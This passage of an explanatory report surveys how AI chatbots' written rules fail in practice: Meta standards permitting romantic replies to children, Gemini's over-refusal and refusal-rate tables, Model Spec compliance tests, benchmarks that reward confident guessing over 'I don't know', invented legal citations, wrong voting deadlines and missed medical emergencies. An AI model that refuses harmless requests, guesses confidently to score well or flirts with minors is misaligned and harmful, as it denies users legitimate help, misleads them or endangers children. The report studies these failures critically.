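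The document noted that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rule set only a minimum standard. Even so, a worker who checked a romantic reply to a child against the standards would have had to pass it, and a test built from them would have passed it too. The cost-based test of the hospital software had the same flaw. The document shows that Meta's rules allowed such replies, but not how often the company's chatbots gave them.

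Meta confirmed that the standards document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. It later called their inclusion an error, but its chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. In a letter published by his office, Senator Markey called the inclusion of the rule inexplicable and again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. He also noted that the standards repeatedly used children in hypothetical examples, although Meta says it bars them from its platforms.

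### Gemini's pictures of people and the cost of refusing

Google made the opposite error in February 2024, when it was trying to prevent offensive pictures. It suspended Gemini's feature for drawing people about three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Image generators had previously produced violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people, so Google tuned the feature to avoid these. It also wanted the feature to work for users around the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see people of several ethnicities, so Google tuned Gemini to show such a range.

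Showing a range of people is a sensible default when a request doesn't specify who to show. But Google had not accounted for requests where a range is clearly wrong, such as one for a white veterinarian with a dog or for people in a particular historical setting. As a result, Gemini produced inaccurate historical images. Raghavan called the cause "tuning" and did not say how much of it was written instructions and how much was training. The remedy would be similar either way, because Google needed to specify when the default applied.

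Over time, Gemini also became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts entirely because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Researchers call this over-refusal, which means refusing or diluting legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. Text models do it too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes how a filter on Claude Opus 4 blocked a user's request for a synthetic biology study plan. Another user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust that poses no security risk. Several larger models refused, while smaller ones answered.

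*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured the problem in August 2026. Six models each answered 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, and an answer counted as a refusal only if two AI judges agreed. The table compares results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The figures for Claude Opus 5 include prompts that Anthropic's filter stopped, while the figures for the other models count only refusals that the model itself wrote.

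| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, with filter | 94.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.2% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 71.2% | 26.3% |

Haiku 4.5 refused the largest share of harmful requests but also refused nearly half of the harmless ones, while Gemini 3 Flash refused the fewest harmless requests but let through more than a sixth of the harmful ones. A developer who only makes a model refuse more often therefore shifts the harm to people with legitimate questions. This trade-off varies between models, however. Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini stopped almost the same share of harmful requests, but Opus 5's refusal rate on harmless ones was 8 percentage points lower. GPT-5.6 sol may be stricter than it looks, since OpenAI's own filter blocked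 another 146 prompts across all the test sets.

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would encounter, because FalseReject uses requests chosen as likely to cause mistakes. On XSTest, an older and easier set, none of the six models refused more than 2.8% of the harmless prompts. Counting refusals by their opening words inflated GPT-5 mini's overall refusal rate from 20.9% to 32.8%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered.

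A developer also needs to know which part of the product refused. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the filter on Opus 5 blocked 17.4% and the model declined a further 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the refusals came from the filter, so retraining the model would not have changed them.

### What published rulebooks can fix

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public attempts to write out behavioural rules at length. When Chan wrote his analysis, no other company had clearly published anything similar, so outsiders had no comparable document to check for xAI, Meta or Google.

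The Model Spec deals most directly with rules that are too general. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Nobody can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults apply only until someone asks for something else, so a user who wants to be roasted can set aside the default against abuse. This kind of ranking is meant to settle conflicts like the one xAI reported, in which Grok's instructions on tone displaced its core values. The Model Spec also gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers to difficult requests. OpenAI observes that "be honest" is a good value but not enough to decide every case, so the Model Spec explains how to combine honesty with warmth. The model should be polite but should not tell white lies.

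Anthropic's constitution, which it rewrote in 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a commentary written from within OpenAI, compares it to a letter that offers Claude wisdom and advice. Relying on judgement could help in situations that no rule anticipates, but it makes the model's intended behaviour harder to state in advance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) raised this objection to an earlier version, arguing that the document does not fully specify the AI's behaviour when principles conflict if the AI decides how to balance them.

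Detailed rules can also conflict. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search for contradictions between rules of equal authority. For each one, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which no answer could satisfy both rules. It reported 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, but under another, the code it produces should normally run. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions. Five conflicts among 405 rules is few, although the search may have missed others. A search for contradictions would not have caught Meta's rule about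 children, which could be entirely consistent with the rest of its standards.

Publishing rules is a better safeguard against a rule that is simply wrong, because outsiders can object to it. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec. Meta removed its rule only after journalists asked about it, and might never have written it in a document meant for the public. But Chan points out that a company is unlikely to publish intentions it knows are objectionable. He also warns that pressure to prove compliance could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out those that are hard to follow.

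Getting a model to apply a rule as intended is harder, because even careful readers can interpret the same rule differently. Zhang and colleagues gave three leading models the full Model Spec and asked them to judge 5,000 answers from OpenAI models against it. The prompts forced a choice between competing values, so they were harder than most real requests. Claude Sonnet 4 found fault with 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on only 68–77% of the answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false, but Claude judged that the omissions breached factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different interpretations of the rules rather than careless mistakes.

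The same study found a way to locate unclear rules. Where five OpenAI models gave similar answers, all five broke the Model Spec in only 0.7% of cases, by a majority vote of the judges. Where their answers differed most, all five broke it in 9.7% of cases. If several very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. For example, the researchers found conflicts between assuming that users have good intentions and restricting information that could be dangerous.

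### How closely models follow the rules

In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover all the Spec's sections on text. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three haikus. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The older models were at some disadvantage because OpenAI had changed the rules since training them.

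The prompts in this test are simple, everyday requests that don't try to trick the model, and the score gives a minor style lapse the same weight as a dangerous answer. OpenAI also gave the grader a short note on what compliance meant for each prompt. These notes made the grading more accurate, even though the Model Spec should in theory have been enough. This again suggests that the text alone can be read in different ways.

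Earlier outside research found a similar level of compliance with Anthropic's document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their providers' published rules, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution in force at the time. Rhodes and Singer published a harder test in *BMMS* in November 2026. They turned each rule into four requests: a plain one, one set in a scenario, a borderline case and one that pressured the model to break the rule. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's strictest rules, those worded with terms such as "must", in 36.2% of these tests, and broke 70.7% of those rules at least once. On Anthropic's constitution, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke no strict rule in 88 tests, and a Claude Sonnet model broke one in 3 of 87.

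Part of this gap comes from the documents. The two Claude models failed about 19% of the strict tests when Rhodes and Singer applied OpenAI's rules to them, and models from unrelated companies also scored better on Anthropic's document. Another part comes from pressure. GPT-4o's overall compliance score was 21 points lower on requests designed to pressure it than on plain requests, while the Claude models' scores hardly changed.

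The results also depend on which model judges the answers. Rhodes and Singer used Claude Opus 4.5, then had models from Google and OpenAI score some of the same answers. On that sample, GPT-4o's rate of strict violations was 35.0% with the Claude judge and 22.5% and 42.5% with the other two. All three judges still rated the Claude models as more compliant with their own document, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The method probably also overstates violations, because it sometimes dropped a rule's qualifications and left out 88 rules about prohibited content, which models tend to obey. Testing those rules would have meant requesting that content.

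Newer models do better but still break strict rules. On a smaller set of tests given to both models, GPT-4o failed 41.5% and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, failed 31.7%. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong behaviour in other situations.

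## Confident false answers and tests that reward guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) repeats the company's Model Spec rule that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Chatbots often break this rule. They state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and researchers call these plausible false statements hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

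They argue that pre-training makes such errors likely, and that the errors are hard to remove because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A base model learns spelling well because the same patterns recur throughout its training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so the model cannot work out a person's birthday if it is missing from the text. But the model has still learned that a date usually follows the words "was born on".

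Kalai and colleagues make this precise by relating the task of writing true statements to the task of recognising them. They turn the language model into a classifier, which labels a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then imagine testing this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

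The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

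Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, but never mentions the person in question. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The classifier cannot distinguish the right date from the others, so it is wrong half the time. With δ at zero, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. A random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is close to the true figure.

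Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed can be used to estimate how common such gaps are. It uses the share of observations that occur only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A calibrated base model supplies dates for these people about as often as real text would, and nearly all of the dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, so the errors fall mainly on those it never saw. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

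The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaning the data would not solve the problem. Real text contains mistakes and myths, which can add to the error rate. But the result applies only to calibrated base models. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a chatbot some way in that direction by teaching it to abstain when it is unsure.

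### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% confident in an answer earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a change that makes a model more cautious can look as if it made the model worse.

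In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, or standard tests, from popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI model to grade replies to real users out of ten. Under its grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

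The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. If the test's designer wants answers only above a confidence of t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess at 10% confidence now scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, so abstaining is much better. At 75% confidence the two choices are equal, and at 80% answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

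OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table also shows the average score per 100 questions under two penalties, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

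o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, although it gives almost three times as many false answers. Either penalty reverses the order, but both models then score less than zero, the score they would have got by never answering. Even the more cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

The abstaining model, GPT-5-mini, could answer about as many questions correctly as o4-mini. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in Nature, repeated the comparison and again found GPT-5-mini less accurate, with 16.0% of answers right against 20.6% for o4-mini. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count, so they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

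### Error rates in 2026

The Nature paper also tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a check for hallucinations. In the check, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the results without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong and missing answers were calculated by subtracting the published scores, so they may be off by about a point because of rounding.

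| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Without the check, three of the four models almost always answered, and all four gave false answers to more than a quarter of the questions. With the check, every model made fewer errors but was also less accurate, so a developer ranked on accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out. When the researchers wrote a one-point penalty into each question, the check improved every model's score.

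Stating the rule helped even without the check. With the same penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough to larger penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering many questions they should have declined.

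Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. On the factual test AA-Omniscience, the "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. The blog Live in the Future lists spring 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, so it answered about 37% wrongly and abstained on only 6%.

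Some developers now report errors as well as accuracy, but there is little sign that the leading benchmarks have changed their main scores. Kalai and colleagues mention that Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. SimpleQA has always counted unanswered questions separately. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the aim was for models to give as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible. Yet companies often quote only the benchmark's accuracy figure, as Google did when it launched Gemini 3. The Nature paper still called accuracy a dominant measure in April 2026, although its review of benchmarks was by then ten months old.

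### Objections to the explanation

Users might not want a chatbot that abstains much more often. With the consistency check, GPT-5 left 44% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. Per 100 questions, it gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile for users who mind a wrong answer at least a quarter as much as they value a right one. Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones, so users would have to mind a wrong answer about half as much as they value a right one. Someone looking for ideas might prefer a guess, but a person checking the weight limit of a lift should prefer no answer to a guess.

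Users also cannot always tell which answers are wrong, so they may give a convincing false date a thumbs-up and an honest "I don't know" a thumbs-down. The A/B tests that favoured flattery in ChatGPT could favour confident guessing for the same reason, even if every public benchmark changed its scoring. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. A chatbot can avoid both a bare refusal and a guess by giving the part of the answer it is sure of, asking what the user means or saying where to look.

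The evidence that benchmarks are to blame is also indirect. The calculation proves that guessing raises a score, but nobody has shown how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from pursuing those scores. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which sets its own training rewards and can change them without waiting for leaderboards to change. It released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure from accuracy scores.

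Better models and web search may reduce errors without any change in scoring. OpenAI says that some models already reach almost 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA. But it argues that some questions will always be impossible to answer, because the information does not exist or the question is ambiguous, and that a model trained to guess will still guess when its search finds nothing. This is true, though the harm will become rare if such questions do.

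Defining what counts as false is also difficult. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defined a fact as any statement that could occur in the kind of text the model learned from. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement missing from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer theory avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors without specifying how to tell them apart. That is enough for the proof, but anyone who builds a test still has to decide how to treat answers that are vague, outdated or partly right.

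### Invented citations in court filings

Legal citations are easy to invent convincingly because they follow the same format. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, he punished them mainly for standing by the false cases instead of correcting the record.

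The pre-training theory's account of errors about facts that appear only once in the training text does not explain these invented citations well. Publications usually appear many times because other works cite them, so Kalai and colleagues would expect few errors of that kind. They suggest instead that a neural network stores references less reliably than an ordinary database of titles. A legal research tool that looks up each citation in such a database addresses this weakness directly, whereas a penalty for wrong answers would help only if the model could detect that its citation was doubtful.

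Lawyers continued to make the same mistake after the risk became well known. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a brief. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented. In May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

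Claude invented the quotations, but the lawyer had a professional duty to check them and had already seen Claude make the same error. People who represent themselves may be less likely to spot a false citation. In a June 2023 case in Maine, the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and imposed legal fees and costs. Opposing parties also spend time and money looking for decisions that do not exist.

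Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. But new cases have become less frequent. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions, and the decline could also be due to lawyers becoming more careful.

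The database cannot show how often AI invents citations. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the database probably misses many other cases. Judges and opponents overlook some false citations, courts do not always mention those they find, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases researchers search.

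Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. The same gap limits comparisons between countries and products. In June 2026 the United States accounted for 1,116 of about 1,600 cases, but its court records are also unusually easy to search. ChatGPT appears especially often, perhaps because so many people use it. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". The count is good evidence that courts keep encountering the problem, but we can infer little from it about how likely any one AI-assisted filing is to contain it.

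### Wrong answers about how to vote

A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 provides an error rate, because the researchers chose the questions and checked every kind of answer. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. The consultancy put real voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

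Error rates varied widely between products around this average. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for online and postal registration that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to register by either method.

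Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions and was still testing them. Anthropic objected that part of the study used its API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model, so some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said a separate internal study had found similar results from Claude through the API and the website. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate.

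Claude's result also shows the limits of a general test of abstention. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the SimpleQA questions, far more than its three rivals, yet Claude had the highest error rate on voting questions that NPR reports for any of the chatbots. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude. They also cover different kinds of facts. The answers to SimpleQA questions stay the same, while election rules differ between states and change over time. A model that learned last year's deadline may have good reason to be confident in it, and penalising guesses does not help when the model has no sign that its information is out of date.

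In another autumn test, Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of election answers from eight chatbots, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. The nonprofit's study found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers to all types of question, but the tests used different questions and may have set different standards for an error, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Forum AI also found that chatbots made more mistakes about voting procedures than about candidates. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as Pennsylvania's deadline to apply for a postal ballot, a week after the real one. Google said it applies strict quality controls to election topics.

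Neither test shows how many people followed a wrong answer or failed to vote because of one. In a survey that UA.News cites, only 40% of Americans trusted AI tools to tell them when, where and how to vote.

Providers can reduce the risk by sending voters to an official source, a form of abstention that still helps the user. An earlier study, from early 2024, found that more than half of five models' election answers were inaccurate. One of the five, Meta's Llama 2, wrongly answered that Californians could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that its public assistant had mostly answered the same questions by directing people to their state's election authorities, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

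## Medical advice and tests that leave out the patient

The election tests graded what chatbots wrote but did not measure what voters did after reading it. That omission can matter a lot in medicine, where a model can pass a licensing exam and name the right illness from a written case but help a sick person no more than a web search would.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this difference in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, the patient should choose. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions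 each patient should consider.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of the five options and named the conditions behind their choice. A list counted as correct if it contained at least one condition from the doctors' lists. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

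The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when it talked to a participant.

| Model | Alone: relevant condition | Alone: right level of care | With a participant: relevant condition mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

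Participants using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. In every group using one, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. The models alone were better at identifying the illness than at judging its urgency, and chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average.

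### Where the information was lost

Participants did not always give the model the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told the one who said the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which details matter, but GPT-4o recommended rest without this crucial detail.

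Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer only about half as often. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Some judged the advice by how it was delivered, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

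Exam questions leave out both steps. The question already contains the relevant facts, and the model only has to choose an answer. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. But their scores on a condition had little relation to how well participants did with the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

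Simulated patients were not much better as a guide to how real people would do. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose wrongly. Where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on a scenario, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing care and no better at naming conditions. One likely reason is that GPT-4o turns a written case into a clear message in much the same way each time, while people leave out different things.

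The participants were not ill, and real fear or pain might change how people describe symptoms and follow advice. This limits how far the results apply to actual patients, but the same was true of the control group.

### ChatGPT Health and the format of the test

The models in that study are now old. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, or advice on how urgently someone needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used 30 cases written by clinicians, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. For each prompt, ChatGPT Health had to choose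 one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, rather than getting emergency care, in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). In 65% of responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home, it recommended more care than necessary, mostly a doctor's appointment. A banner with the number of a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none once the researchers added normal test results to his message.

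The 52% figure covers only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency in 128 responses. The main result therefore shows a weakness in recognising emergencies that depend on how an illness is developing, not that the product misses half of all emergencies.

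OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had designed the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time. OpenAI also states in a disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew in response that people will realistically use it that way because access to care is limited.

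A later experiment supports part of OpenAI's objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 case descriptions to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer or both, but kept the medical facts the same.

| Wording and form of answer | Emergencies rated as less urgent | All cases rated within the accepted range |
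|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one of four letters | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, one of four letters | 20.8% | 84.4% |

Many of the apparent errors arose when AI judges converted the free answers to the four-point scale. When the ketoacidosis case gave only symptoms, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges often scored this advice as recommending care within 24–48 hours. Across all the free answers to patient-style messages, 60% depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The original test had prohibited clarifying questions, which might have been the right response, much as the benchmarks discussed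 earlier give no credit for "I don't know".

The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not clear it. The models also gave new answers in each format, so some of the advice may have changed along with the scoring. In every format, most answers to the asthma case without test results recommended less urgent care than the emergency department, although the doctor who checked a sample did not think the case clearly required an emergency visit. Follow-up questions help only if people answer them well and understand the advice, which participants in Bean's study had trouble doing.

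OpenAI's later tests also leave out the patient. In 2026 it reported that a panel of doctors had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model, above answers written by other doctors. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that the comparison covered 3,500 responses and that OpenAI had not published the results for outside review. An independent study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk breathing problems, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Both tests graded the text of the answers and did not measure what a patient would have done next.

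### Simulated cases and real patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows how good AI has become at diagnosis itself. It coordinates several AI agents that start from a short description of the complaint, ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports the results Microsoft published in Science in October 2026. On 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%.

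Most of this ability came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the difficult cases without the other agents, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The comparison did not include specialists or medical teams, who usually handle such cases.

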